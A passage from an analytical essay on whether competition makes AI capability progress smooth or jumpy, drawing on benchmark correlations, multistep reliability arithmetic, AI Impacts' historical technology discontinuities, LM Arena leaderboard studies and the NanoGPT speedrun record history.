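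Benchmarks agree partly because newer models are better at nearly everything, so almost any two tests will rank a 2019 model below a 2025 one. When Zhu removed the release-date trend, the leading factor's share of what the benchmarks had in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the margin of error included no fall at all. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) compared models within shorter periods on four benchmarks. The leading component accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. The later period had only four models, so this is weak evidence that abilities have become less correlated.

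Even with a strong general factor, a model can be months ahead or behind in a particular capability. Suppose the models in a sample came out evenly over three years and general ability rose steadily throughout. The standard deviation of their release dates is then 10.4 months. If general ability accounts for 80% of the variation in some capability, the standard deviation of the remaining part is half that of the general part, since √(0.2/0.8) = 0.5, which is equivalent to about five months of progress. A typical model will therefore be about five months ahead of or behind what its general ability implies. If the deviations follow a bell curve, one model in twenty will be off by more than ten months, a considerable surprise in a technology only a few years old.

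Most of the benchmarks in these studies are also ones that developers want to do well on. Epoch AI's general index of ability includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks (*Domain-specific ECI*). When Epoch AI built a separate cybersecurity index, Anthropic's model Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend.

A deeper problem with inferring spillovers from correlations is that scores can be correlated without spillovers. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds that would produce much the same scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability improves everything. In the "contingent" world, every ability needs its own work, and developers do all of it because customers want models that can do many things. In Haupt and colleagues' model, the deep world has a single activity that raises every score. The contingent world has a separate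 activity for each score, so M has no off-diagonal terms, but every benchmark has a positive weight. A dangerous capability that nobody rewards would improve with the rest in the deep world but not in the contingent one.

Epoch AI found a hint of the contingent world, in which models' strengths depend on what their developers prioritize. After accounting for general ability, the largest remaining difference was between models that were good at carrying out tasks in software but weaker at vision and mathematics, and models with the opposite profile. The five models that best fit the first profile were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which is consistent with Anthropic's emphasis on coding agents. The difference was only borderline statistically significant, and Epoch AI does not consider it strong evidence.

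The correlations therefore make it likely that dangerous capabilities grow with general ability, but they cannot show how much those capabilities would grow without developers deliberately working on them. A better test would use a capability that no developer had trained for, although outsiders rarely know enough about the training data to be sure that none had.

### Where jumps could come from

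Some tasks have many steps and succeed only if every step goes right. If a model completes each step with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes all *n* steps with probability pⁿ. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out that once *p* is high, a small gain in *p* greatly increases the length of the tasks a model can finish. The longest task it can complete half the time has ln(0.5)/ln(*p*) steps.

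| Reliability per step | Success on ten steps | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 3 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 7 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 14 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 69 |

Raising the reliability of each step from 0.5 to 0.8 adds only 11 percentage points to success on the ten-step task. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.95, half as large an improvement, adds 49. If three successive models each raised per-step reliability by 0.05, starting from 0.8, success on the whole task would go from 11% to 20%, then 35%, then 60%. Anyone who extrapolated from the early scores would be surprised by the later ones, even though per-step reliability had risen by the same amount each time.

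Whether this counts as a jump depends on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that a small step in a benchmark score can be a large gain in capability, or the reverse. For dangerous capabilities, there is often reason to use the success rate on the whole task, because an attacker who gets through nine of the ten stages of a break-in may do no damage. The success rate on each step is more useful for forecasting because it starts to change earlier.

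Better tools can have the same effect without any change in the model. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) considers an agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps, whose work goes through a check after each one. The effective reliability of a step becomes

p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr

Here *c* is the chance that the check catches a real error, *r* is the chance that the agent then repairs it, *f* is the chance of a false alarm, and *b* is the chance that the resulting "correction" spoils a correct step. Suppose *p* is 0.9, the check catches 80% of errors, and the agent repairs 75% of those. If false alarms affect 5% of correct steps and spoil 20% of those, p′ is 0.951, and success on ten steps rises from 35% to 61%. Adding such a check to a year-old model could therefore reveal a large gain overnight, which would be a case of late elicitation.

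Real agents don't follow the formula exactly. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long tasks to 0.44 in the last third, and that agents rarely recovered after an error. Tasks also differ in difficulty, which can make progress more gradual. If a model's reliability per step is 0.99 on half of all ten-step tasks and 0.8 on the other half, its average is about 0.9, but it completes 51% of the tasks, compared with about a third if its reliability were the same on every task. Progress should still be slow at first and then rapid, but the formula is too imprecise to predict exact dates.

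An overhang can produce a jump even without multiple steps. The worked example shows this if it includes a third, equally costly activity that raises only the dangerous capability, by 2 for each unit of effort. While developers compete only on the first capability, nobody does this work and the dangerous capability stays at 0.6. If somebody then gives the dangerous capability a weight of 1, it rises to 4.96, more than eight times its earlier level, while the first capability rises only from 2 to 2.6. The missing training need not come from a developer, since a criminal group could do it on an openly available model.

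The jump is sudden because demand changes suddenly. If interest grew slowly, each increase of 0.1 in the weight would add about 0.44 to the capability, and the overhang would disappear gradually. Holmstrom and Milgrom give one reason why interest might start abruptly. If even the first hour of work on a task is unwelcome, an employer must pay a fixed minimum to get anyone to do it, and so has reason to ask for either a substantial amount of the work or none. A laboratory that must hire biologists before it can train a model on biology faces a similar fixed cost.

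Infrequent testing can make steady growth look like a leap. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. On that trend, monthly tests would show increases of about 16%, while two tests 18 months apart would show a 14-fold increase. Even at the institute's earlier estimate of one doubling every eight months, the 18-month increase would be nearly fivefold. AI Impacts' method corrects for such gaps, but it needs an earlier trend, so it can't be applied to a first test.

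### Four predictions

The theory of contests and the multitask model together predict four things:

1. On a metric that many close rivals compete on, the frontier should rise in small, frequent steps. If one developer is far ahead, steps should be rarer and larger.
2. A capability outside the contest should grow more slowly than it would if developers competed on it, but it should speed up and slow down with general ability. If it stood still for years while the leaderboards rose, the spillovers would have to be very small.
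3. Capabilities that require many successful steps in a row should show larger steps in overall success than capabilities that require only one, whether or not anyone competes on them.
4. If a surprise came from a late look, retrospective testing should find intermediate scores in older models. If the jump was real, the older models should score close to the earlier level, with nothing in between.

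A researcher could easily mistake the effect of a task's length for the effect of neglect. Breaking into a network takes many steps and answering a biology question may take one, so hacking ability could jump more even if developers gave both equal attention. A fair comparison would use tasks of similar length or score each stage separately.

Retrospective testing also needs partial scores, because a model with a reliability of 0.5 per step would almost always fail a ten-step task. The older models need the same prompts, tools and number of attempts as the new one, or the comparison won't separate improvements in elicitation from improvements in the models.

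An overhang also makes a jump harder to interpret, because older models may score badly as released but need only a little training to do well. Researchers can check for this by giving the older models the same small amount of training that produced the jump. If they then perform almost as well as the new model, the capability had been achievable for some time.

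## Historical technology trends: main purposes against side features

If competition smooths progress, past technologies should have jumped less often on the features people were competing to improve than on other features. The largest collection of relevant cases comes from AI Impacts, which measures a jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. It collected the cases to learn how easy it is to find abrupt progress in history, and in what circumstances it occurs.

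AI Impacts asked for suggestions on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty and searched for images of abrupt-looking graphs. It collected about ninety suggestions and looked for data on some of them, leaving around fifty unexamined or unfinished. It ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to deaths from syphilis.

The George Washington Bridge in New York shows how the scoring works. The record for the longest suspension span rose from 176 metres in 1826 to 564 metres in 1929, or 3.8 metres a year (Korzekwa 2020, *Description vs simulated prediction*). In 1931 the new bridge added just over 500 metres to the record, equal to more than 130 years of progress at the earlier rate.

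AI Impacts found 88 jumps of at least ten years, but only 20 were robust, or clear breaks with an established trend. These ten events produced the robust jumps of more than a century:

| Event | Metric | Jump in years | What its makers mainly wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | 8,500 | A royal tomb |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | 400 | Passenger travel to the Far East |
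| First Atlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Fast messages |
| Second Atlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | Fast messages |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | To shell Paris from 75 miles away |
| First non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | To cross without stopping |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | 132 | A road over the Hudson |
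| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | 7,000 | A far more powerful bomb |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | 500 | To strike another continent |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 | Superconduction at higher temperatures |

In at least four of these cases (the two telegraphs, the bomb and the superconductor), the metric was close to what people were trying to improve. So a metric can jump even when people are deliberately trying to improve it. To find out whether deliberate effort makes a jump less likely, we also need to compare these cases with trends that didn't jump.

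### Features and performance

AI Impacts sorted its metrics by how closely they matched the purpose of the work. Features, such as the size of a ship, are desirable but far from the whole purpose, while performance measures, such as the amount of cotton one worker can clean in a day, come close to it. The group also separated products from technical quantities, such as the energy of particles in an accelerator.

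| Kind of metric | Trends | Jumps of 10+ years | Jumps per trend | Jumps of 100+ years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature | 16 | 73 | 4.6 | 32 |
| Technical feature | 8 | 8 | 1.0 | 3 |
| Product performance | 6 | 2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 5 | 0.6 | 4 |

Product features jumped about 14 times as often as product performance. This ratio is weaker support for the claim than it looks, because the 73 jumps came from only 48 events in five areas: tall structures, ships, Atlantic crossings, altitude and bridges. The Empire State Building alone counts four times because it broke four overlapping height records.

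Counting trends is safer than counting jumps. At least one jump occurred in 13 of the 16 product-feature trends and in two of the six performance trends. If the kind of metric made no difference, a gap at least that wide would occur about 5% of the time. For jumps of more than a century, the counts are 11 of 16 and none of six, a gap that would occur by chance about 1% of the time. Both percentages are too low because the calculation treats overlapping trends as independent.

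The series also differ greatly in length. Some height records go back 12,000 years, while the chess series covers 34. But if we count only jumps since 1900, product features still have 26 jumps and performance has one, so length can't explain most of the difference. The shape of the assumed trend matters more for ships. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* notes that the Royal Navy's ships grew along an accelerating curve. A forecaster who expected that curve would have seen no jumps in naval ship size, which removes 19 of the 73.

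The way AI Impacts chose its metrics is a more serious problem. If somebody reported that fishing hooks had suddenly become much stronger, the researchers would look up the strength of hooks, but also their cost and how many fish one hook could catch. In such a case, they would include the feature because it jumped, and the performance measure only because it was related to that feature. Features would then look jumpier than performance in the collection even if they were no jumpier in general.

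Performance might also be smoother because it depends on many features, so a leap in one has only a modest effect on the total. This explanation doesn't involve effort or competition. AI Impacts asks whether trends with more parts are smoother, and observes that the basic physical quantities it studied were not especially jumpy, which is some evidence against the idea.

Comparing two measures of the same invention avoids some of these difficulties. Nuclear weapons released thousands of times more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives, but AI Impacts found no clear improvement in energy per dollar. The first Atlantic telegraph carried short messages far faster than a ship, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have delivered anything longer than about 1,400 words sooner. In both cases the narrow measure jumped and a broader one improved much less, although the cost data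 for explosives are weak.

Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, suggests that the first version of a new technology is usually almost useless because the easiest way to reach a milestone is to improve the one quality it requires and sacrifice the rest. For example, the first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship. Korzekwa says the essay presents its patterns without proving them, and gives about a 50% chance that at least one is mostly wrong.

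None of this directly tests the effect of competition, because people can compete hard to improve a side feature while neglecting a main purpose. AI Impacts lists as an open question whether trends jump less when people put more effort into improving them directly.

### Chess, image recognition and the Paris Gun

Computer chess is probably the clearest case of smooth progress under competition. The Swedish Chess Computer Association plays programs against one another and rates them on the Elo scale, which is based on wins and losses. Between 1984 and 2018, the best program's rating never jumped ten years or more ahead of its trend. The largest departure AI Impacts mentions was about four years ahead, in 2008. Particle accelerators, whose builders have long competed for higher energies, also had no ten-year jump on any of three measures.

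AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, is a weaker example than it looks. Programs had five guesses at the main object in each photograph. The best entry was wrong on 28.2% of images in 2010, 25.8% in 2011 and 16.4% in 2012. At the earlier rate of 2.4 points a year, AlexNet made almost four years of progress in one, a jump of about three years. Even a perfect program would have scored a jump of only 9.75 years, because only 25.8 points were left to gain, so AlexNet could not have reached the ten-year threshold on this scale. AI Impacts also found no ten-year jump when it used the logarithm or the inverse of the error rate, which have no such ceiling, but the earlier trend is very short, with only two points.

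The Paris Gun is the best-known example of a jump in a side feature. Germany built it to frighten Parisians, and its shells reached an altitude of 42 kilometres. It was a poor weapon because its payload was small, its barrel wore out quickly and it was accurate enough only to hit a city. AI Impacts suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anybody thought it worth building, which would make it an overhang. The jump in altitude fits the claim, since nobody was competing to send shells higher.

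But a shell's height and range are closely connected. Without air resistance, a shell fired at 45 degrees climbs to a quarter of the distance it covers. The gun set an altitude record because its designers wanted range, so range may well have jumped too. AI Impacts has no series for the range of guns, so the case can't show that the side effect progressed less smoothly than the main purpose. It does show how a jump in one can carry over to the other. If developers compete on one capability and a dangerous one depends on it as closely as height depends on range, the two will jump together.

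### Why the Atlantic crossing jumped

Shipping companies competed for decades over the fastest Atlantic crossing, and the fastest passenger liner held a title called the Blue Riband. Between 1841 and 1909, the record rose from about 11 knots to 26, or 0.22 knots a year. Then in 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in a converted bomber at 106 knots:

(106 − 26) ÷ 0.22 − 10 ≈ 350 years

The pilots were also competing for a large cash prize that the *Daily Mail* had offered for the first non-stop flight, and several teams entered once the First World War was over. The record quadrupled despite this competition, so competition does not always lead to small steps.

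The jump happened because an aeroplane's speed could not count in this record until the plane could cross the ocean. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, close to the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909. With enough range, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But it could fly only hundreds of feet, and the shortest crossing was about 1,600 miles. Over the next 16 years, designers increased both speed and range. When planes could fly far enough to cross, all the speed gained in the meantime entered the record at once. AI Impacts' separate series for airspeed had no jump of ten years or more until 1956.

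The prize also rewarded crossing the ocean, regardless of speed. Korzekwa describes the aircraft as heavily optimised for range at the expense of other useful qualities. The pilots therefore set the speed record as a by-product, while shipping companies had made speed records their main aim. Competition among those companies had used up many of the easy improvements to ships, but it couldn't do the same for aeroplanes.

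The same pattern appeared later with missiles. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so to reach another continent it must be travelling extremely fast when its engines stop. The first one able to cross the Atlantic was therefore bound to break the speed record for delivering weapons by a wide margin. A forecaster who tracked only that record would have had no warning of the jump, but AI Impacts points out that anyone following rocket speeds could have forecast it.

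### Records for tall buildings

Building height fits the claim worst, because builders openly compete for the title of tallest building and the record has still jumped. The 187-metre Singer Building in New York produced a jump equal to 383 years of progress at the earlier rate in 1908, and the Metropolitan Life Tower, 26 metres taller, produced one of 320 years in 1909. These jumps are large mainly because earlier progress was slow. The record had risen by less than 28 metres between 1221 and 1889, so almost any serious attempt to beat it would have looked like centuries of progress.

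The Eiffel Tower shows how much the measured size of a jump depends on the comparison. It was 131 metres taller than the previous record-holder, the Washington Monument. This was equal to more than 9,000 years of progress at the earlier rate for the tallest structures ever built, a record that had barely moved since the pyramids, but only 54 years at the rate for the tallest structures standing at the time.

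The Burj Khalifa in Dubai is harder to reconcile with the idea that competition smooths progress. By 2009, architects had been competing for the height record for a century, and the previous holder, Taipei 101, was only five years old. The new tower added 319 metres to a record of 509, a robust jump equal to 90 years of progress at the earlier rate. Part of the reason may be that builders can't release a slightly taller version of a skyscraper every few months. A builder has one chance to set a record, and a large margin protects it for longer.

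Korzekwa attributes many height and ship-size records to people who had the means and desire to build something enormous, rather than to new methods. Isambard Kingdom Brunel made the *Great Eastern* about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its cargo holds and ran it at a loss. Such jumps in size can happen whenever someone is willing to pay for them. A reader commenting on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* considers whether AI will follow this pattern, since new systems may mostly be scaled-up versions of old ones, but doubts it because the AI capabilities people fear are worth far more than a building's height.

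### Fifty technologies from a list

Nuño Sempere's survey, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, avoids AI Impacts' practice of looking for jumps. Sempere took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps, and judged each one mostly from its Wikipedia entry. Sempere decided that 19 had jumped, 12 of them in a "big" way, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. Sempere guessed that about four of the 50 technologies (8%) had jumps that would count as large and robust by AI Impacts' standards, compared with 32% of AI Impacts' trends.

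*Added techprior database* (Sempere, 2020), the database behind the survey, lists reasons for the verdicts, and many of them concern price or speed of production. New refining processes made aluminium cheap, and Ford greatly sped up car manufacturing. An automatic machine introduced in 1905 cut the cost of making a gross of glass bottles from $1.80 to between 10 and 12 cents. Manufacturers compete on cost, so these cases are evidence against the idea that jumps occur mainly in side features.

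The survey has no yearly data, however, so intermediate machines could have made some of these changes much more gradual than they appear. Korzekwa found that a supposed jump often shrank or disappeared once earlier, less famous advances were counted. For example, Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 followed two lesser-known gins that had already greatly raised output.

### What carries over to AI

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) covers artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most kinds of work. The group judges jumps of more than about ten years' progress to be rare on natural and desirable metrics, but considers it an open question whether AI will make a large jump. Sempere's adjusted estimate was a 30% chance of a large and robust jump in AI at some point, though Sempere admits having no principled method for the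 adjustment.

Based on the historical record, a broad measure of AI's usefulness is somewhat more likely to rise smoothly than any single capability is. The evidence that competition is the reason is much weaker. Smooth progress in chess and accelerators fits that explanation, but progress in building height doesn't, and AI Impacts' comparison can't separate the effect of competition from the effects of how broad a metric is or how researchers found it.

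The Atlantic flight is another reason to score each part of a task separately. An AI system that can do every part of an attack except one is like an aeroplane that is fast enough but can't yet cross the ocean. Its skill at the other parts may improve for years without affecting the overall result, then affect it all at once when the system can do the missing part.

A jump may also be followed by faster progress. In AI Impacts' data, 15 trends had a sharp change in their rate of growth, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. The group made this count quickly and recommends checking it. If the pattern holds for AI, developers and governments would have less time to respond after a jump than they would expect from the earlier trend.

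The ten-year threshold is so coarse for AI that it could miss even a ten-thousandfold jump in spending. In the discussion of Sempere's survey, one commenter imagined a secret government project that spent about $1 trillion on AI when the largest known projects cost about $100 million. At the rate spending on computing was then growing, this would have put the project slightly under four years ahead.

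## Public AI leaderboards: how large the steps are where everyone competes

Leaderboards for AI models change every few weeks, so they can show jumps far shorter than ten years. On LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), one of the best known, visitors enter a request, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings much like the Elo ratings of chess programs. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

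### A more crowded frontier

Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, treat such a leaderboard as a contest over several capabilities at once. Each developer decides how much to invest in coding, mathematics and so on, and tries to maximise

average over rivals of [Σₖ wₖ × σ(own score in *k* − rival's score in *k*)] − cost

Here wₖ is the weight of category *k*, and σ converts a lead into the probability of winning a vote. A developer gains from every extra vote, even if its rank stays the same.

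Diminishing returns tend to bring developers' scores closer together. Suppose a developer's coding score is ln(1 + *x*), where *x* is its total investment in coding so far. The leader has invested 100 units and a rival 10, and each now adds 10 more. The leader's score rises by 0.09 and the rival's by 0.65, so the gap shrinks by a quarter. Raman and colleagues prove that the gaps eventually vanish if returns keep diminishing and developers improve enough in the categories where they lag. They also show that competition can produce this catching up, but only under demanding conditions. For example, every kind of investment open to a trailing developer must help with the capability it lacks.

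Diminishing returns don't necessarily make the leader's steps smaller. If the leader raised its total investment from 10 units to 100 and then to 1,000, its score would rise by 2.2 and then by 2.3. Its steps would shrink only if its investment grew by a smaller factor each time.

The theoretical model has no stable outcome if returns on investment don't diminish and voters almost always spot the better AI model, however slight its lead. When two developers are tied, each wants to edge ahead. If only one has invested, the other gains by investing twice as much. A contest that heavily rewards tiny leads could therefore encourage large steps even without risky research.

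Raman and colleagues used LM Arena's ratings of 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. They examined the 106 times one of 12 developers replaced its top model, and compared the old and new models in eight categories. For every 10 points by which a developer had trailed its best rival in a category, the new model gained 4.8 points more there. Chance errors in the ratings could produce such a pattern, because a model rated too low by chance appears further behind and its successor appears to improve more. To check this, they split 116,257 votes randomly in half and rated the same models on each half. Errors alone produced a gain of about 1 point for every 10, much less than the 4.8 observed.

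This catching up may have little to do with rivalry. Developers improved most where their own previous model was weak, and once that was taken into account, a stronger rival did not clearly lead to more improvement. Easy gains in weak areas seem to explain this better than developers chasing whoever is ahead.

The field also became more crowded. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the leader's margin over the 10th-ranked model fell by 53%, over the 20th by 61% and over the 50th by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4-fold. Usage also became less concentrated on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. The effective number of developers in use there grew 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. This measure is ten when ten developers have equal shares of usage, and about one when a single developer has nearly all of it.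 Models within 150 points of the leader handled 70% of the traffic.

A longer list of models can explain part of the narrowing. If ratings follow a bell curve, going from 100 models to 400 shrinks the expected gap between first and tenth place by a little under a fifth. Voters may also find it harder to choose between two good answers than between a good one and a bad one, which would compress the ratings at the top. Even if the top models really are close in ability, that doesn't prove that the frontier rises smoothly. If a new method raised every model by 100 points in a month, the gaps between them would stay the same. Raman and colleagues measured the gaps between rival models, not the size of each new record, and they don't claim that leaderboards caused the convergence.

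### Private testing

The published ratings can also hide how a developer reached the top. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million votes on Chatbot Arena and found that the site let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

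To measure the advantage, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One received a rating of 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

The margins of error in this experiment were about ±20 points. If these are the usual 95% margins, the standard error was about 10 points, and a company that submitted 27 identical copies of a model could expect the best to score about 20 points too high. Simulations by Singh and colleagues suggest a larger advantage, but the reported figures conflict, with about 100 points for 10 versions in the paper's summary and about 50 points for 20 versions in its main text.

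This inflates a step most when a company first starts testing privately. If it also tests 27 versions of every later model, each rating contains roughly the same bonus, so the differences between ratings are about right. Testing 54 versions instead would add only about 3 more points.

A company can also hold a private version in reserve until a rival takes the lead. Google's Gemini took first place on 14 November 2024, OpenAI's ChatGPT took it on 20 November, and another version of Gemini took it back the next day. Singh and colleagues doubt that a company could top the list twice in a week without testing several versions in parallel. Nobody outside Google knows whether the second Gemini version was ready before OpenAI's release, but we would expect this sequence if developers time their releases against one another.

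Training on the leaderboard's own data can also produce a step that doesn't reflect broader improvement. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on mixtures with different shares of Arena data. When they raised the share from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test that closely resembles the Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks improved little. A large step of this kind would therefore be a poor warning sign for dangerous capabilities.

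### Bursts on fixed benchmarks

A benchmark with fixed questions and answers doesn't depend on voters or on which opponents a model meets. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, studied 3,765 such benchmarks in computer vision and language processing, using data from the website Papers With Code. They took the 1,079 record histories that had at least five entries over at least a year, and an algorithm sorted these by shape:

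| Shape of the record history | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early growth, then little change | 378 | 35% |
| Little change, then a sharp rise | 241 | 22% |

Researchers have concluded that progress on benchmarks was unpredictable and prone to sudden bursts. One likely reason is that methods moved between fields. People working on text adopted networks designed for images, and people working on images later adopted transformers, an architecture that had succeeded with text. Each field could then gain quickly from years of work in the other.

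So more than a fifth of the histories contained a late burst, even though researchers gain recognition for setting records. But the data probably exaggerate the size of the steps. Ott and colleagues checked a sample and estimated that the website contained only about a third of all record results. If scores on a benchmark rose in nine equal steps and the website listed every third result, they would seem to have risen in three steps, each three times as large.

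Many of the benchmarks also attracted little competition. Only about half had results from three or more dates, and the most popular 22% of language datasets appeared in as many papers as all the rest. A flat stretch might therefore mean that researchers were stuck, or that nobody was trying. If nobody was trying, a later burst would support Christiano's claim instead of contradicting it. One could find out by comparing how often bursts occurred on popular and neglected benchmarks. Ott and colleagues compared popular and unpopular datasets on features such as whether they had a leaderboard, but not on how their record scores changed over time.

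### A fast trend is not a jump

The writer Benjamin Todd, who expected faster progress than most, predicted that by the end of 2026 models would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. They had reached 94% by September, he reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026).

A forecast can miss by that much without any jump. If a score rises by 5 points every month, it gains 60 points in a year, and someone who expected 1 point a month will be 48 points too low. Anyone who follows the scores can notice such a trend and revise their forecast, but they get no warning of a jump.

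Percentages also make steady progress look uneven. A model that scores 33% solves one problem for every two it fails. If each new model doubles that ratio, the score rises from 33% to 50%, 67%, 80%, 89% and 94%. The first doubling adds 17 points and the last only 5. Todd's forecast was therefore about five doublings too low, and how many months that represents depends on how fast the ratio was doubling. After a score of 94%, the next model can gain at most 6 points, however much better it is. Small steps on a nearly saturated benchmark are therefore not evidence that competition smooths progress.

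A model's gain over its predecessor on a general index, which combines several benchmarks, can overstate how far the frontier moved. In October 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis reported that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had taken first place on its index, nine points above its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon. The frontier rose by nine points at most, and by less if another company's model had been ahead of Argon.

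Even that step may not have been a jump, depending on the earlier rate of progress and the date of the previous record. If scores had been rising 3 points a month, a nine-point gain would be a two-month jump if the previous record were a month old, but no jump if it were three months old. Only selected users could use Carbon at first, so its date on the graph depends on whether limited releases count.

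### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, an open speed contest, provides a much more complete series of steps. Contestants train a small language model on eight Nvidia H100 chips until its error in predicting web text falls to a fixed target, and the fastest contestant holds the record. They may change almost anything except the data, and they publish their code so the next person can start from the current best version. The main reward is public credit.

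Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues (2024), in *Modded-NanoGPT*, keep a dated list of the records, which had reached number 41 by October 2025. These are some of them:

| Record | Date | Time before (minutes) | Time after (minutes) | Reduction | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | June 2024 | 45 | 31.4 | 30% | Better training settings and a new way to encode word order |
| 3 | October 2024 | 31.4 | 24.9 | 21% | Muon, a new method of adjusting the model's connections |
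| 5 | October 2024 | 22.3 | 15.2 | 32% | Four changes to the model's design |
| 12 | November 2024 | 7.2 | 5.03 | 30% | A faster way to relate words to one another |
| 21 | January 2025 | 2.992 | 2.933 | 2.0% | Less data in each training step |
| 28 | August 2025 | 2.817 | 2.812 | 0.2% | A small addition to the design |
| 40 | October 2025 | 2.447 | 2.358 | 3.6% | Several minor adjustments |
| 41 | October 2025 | 2.358 | 2.345 | 0.6% | A variant of Muon |

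The median reduction was about 8% for records 2 to 21 but only about 1% for records 22 to 41, and none of the later reductions exceeded 4%. Some of these steps are smaller than the effect of changing the rules or software. Record 21 became almost 3% slower when Jordan and colleagues re-timed it under new rules and with newer software. They also think that records 22 to 25 probably missed the accuracy target narrowly, but let them stand.

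By AI Impacts' method, assuming steady percentage growth, record 5 was the largest jump. Its gain would have taken about 74 days at the average rate since the contest began, but it took three, so the jump was about ten weeks. That figure depends heavily on the four months from June to October 2024, when nobody set a record and the average rate became very slow. For record 12, the jump is a little over three weeks at the average rate since May 2024, but less than two days at the rate since early October.

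The list also includes a burst of progress with no single large jump. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025, then fell by a fifth by October. The full list shows a long run of small improvements, though a graph with only those three dates would look like stagnation followed by a breakthrough.

The size of the steps also depends on how many changes contestants submit at once. Record 5 combined four changes for a reduction of 32%. If the changes had contributed equally and been submitted one at a time, the list would show four reductions of about 9% each.

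### Why the steps shrank

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, classified the 77 records set by March 2026 according to whether their main idea was imported from elsewhere, adapted from an existing technique or invented in the contest (METR, 2026). By then, training time had fallen to 1.43 minutes. Most of the first 20 records used imported or adapted ideas, and only one, Muon, used an invented one. A third of the later records used invented ideas. In total, imported ideas made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas 3.0 times and invented ideas 1.6 times.

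This is good evidence for Shah's explanation. When the contest began, published research contained many improvements that nobody had yet applied to this program. The contestants used them up and then had to invent new ones. METR (2026) estimates that each further 1% now costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour.

A submission from May 2026 shows how hard the late steps are. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes how three Yale students tried about two dozen ideas and cut the record from 81.8 seconds to 81.2, or by 0.7%. Most of the ideas made things worse. Replacing an existing part rarely helped because previous contestants had tuned it for months. The students succeeded by adding a small correction the program lacked. Larger steps may therefore remain possible in directions that contestants haven't explored.

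AI contestants haven't brought back the large gains so far. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two AI agents that ran about 10,000 experiments in two weeks on a separate version of the contest that counts training steps. The better agent lowered the human record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, or by 2%. In the main contest, an automated system from the company Recursive cut the time from 79.7 seconds to 77.5, or by 2.8%, according to BestHub's *Recursive AI’s First Results*.

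The steps might also be shrinking because the training time is approaching a limit. BestHub reports that Recursive's gain closed 18% of the gap to the hardware limit, which would put that limit at about 67 seconds. But *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* argues that training could become several orders of magnitude more efficient if contestants could make larger changes to the model's design. So the 67-second limit may apply only to the current kind of program.

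The speedrun is also unusually favourable to small steps. An attempt takes minutes, everyone can copy the leader, and an improvement of half a percent earns a place on the list. A company training a large model works in secret for months and has to persuade customers that the new version is worth having. Its steps will probably be larger even if the underlying progress is equally smooth.

### The neglected second track

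The speedrun has a second track, for a model nearly three times as large, which allows a rare comparison between a metric people were working on and a similar one they had neglected. The starting time, in May 2024, was 5.8 hours. Nobody set a record until January 2025, when Keller Jordan, who runs the contest, scaled up the program from the first track. The time fell to 29.3 minutes, almost 12 times faster in one step. Each of the next six records cut the time by less than 5%.

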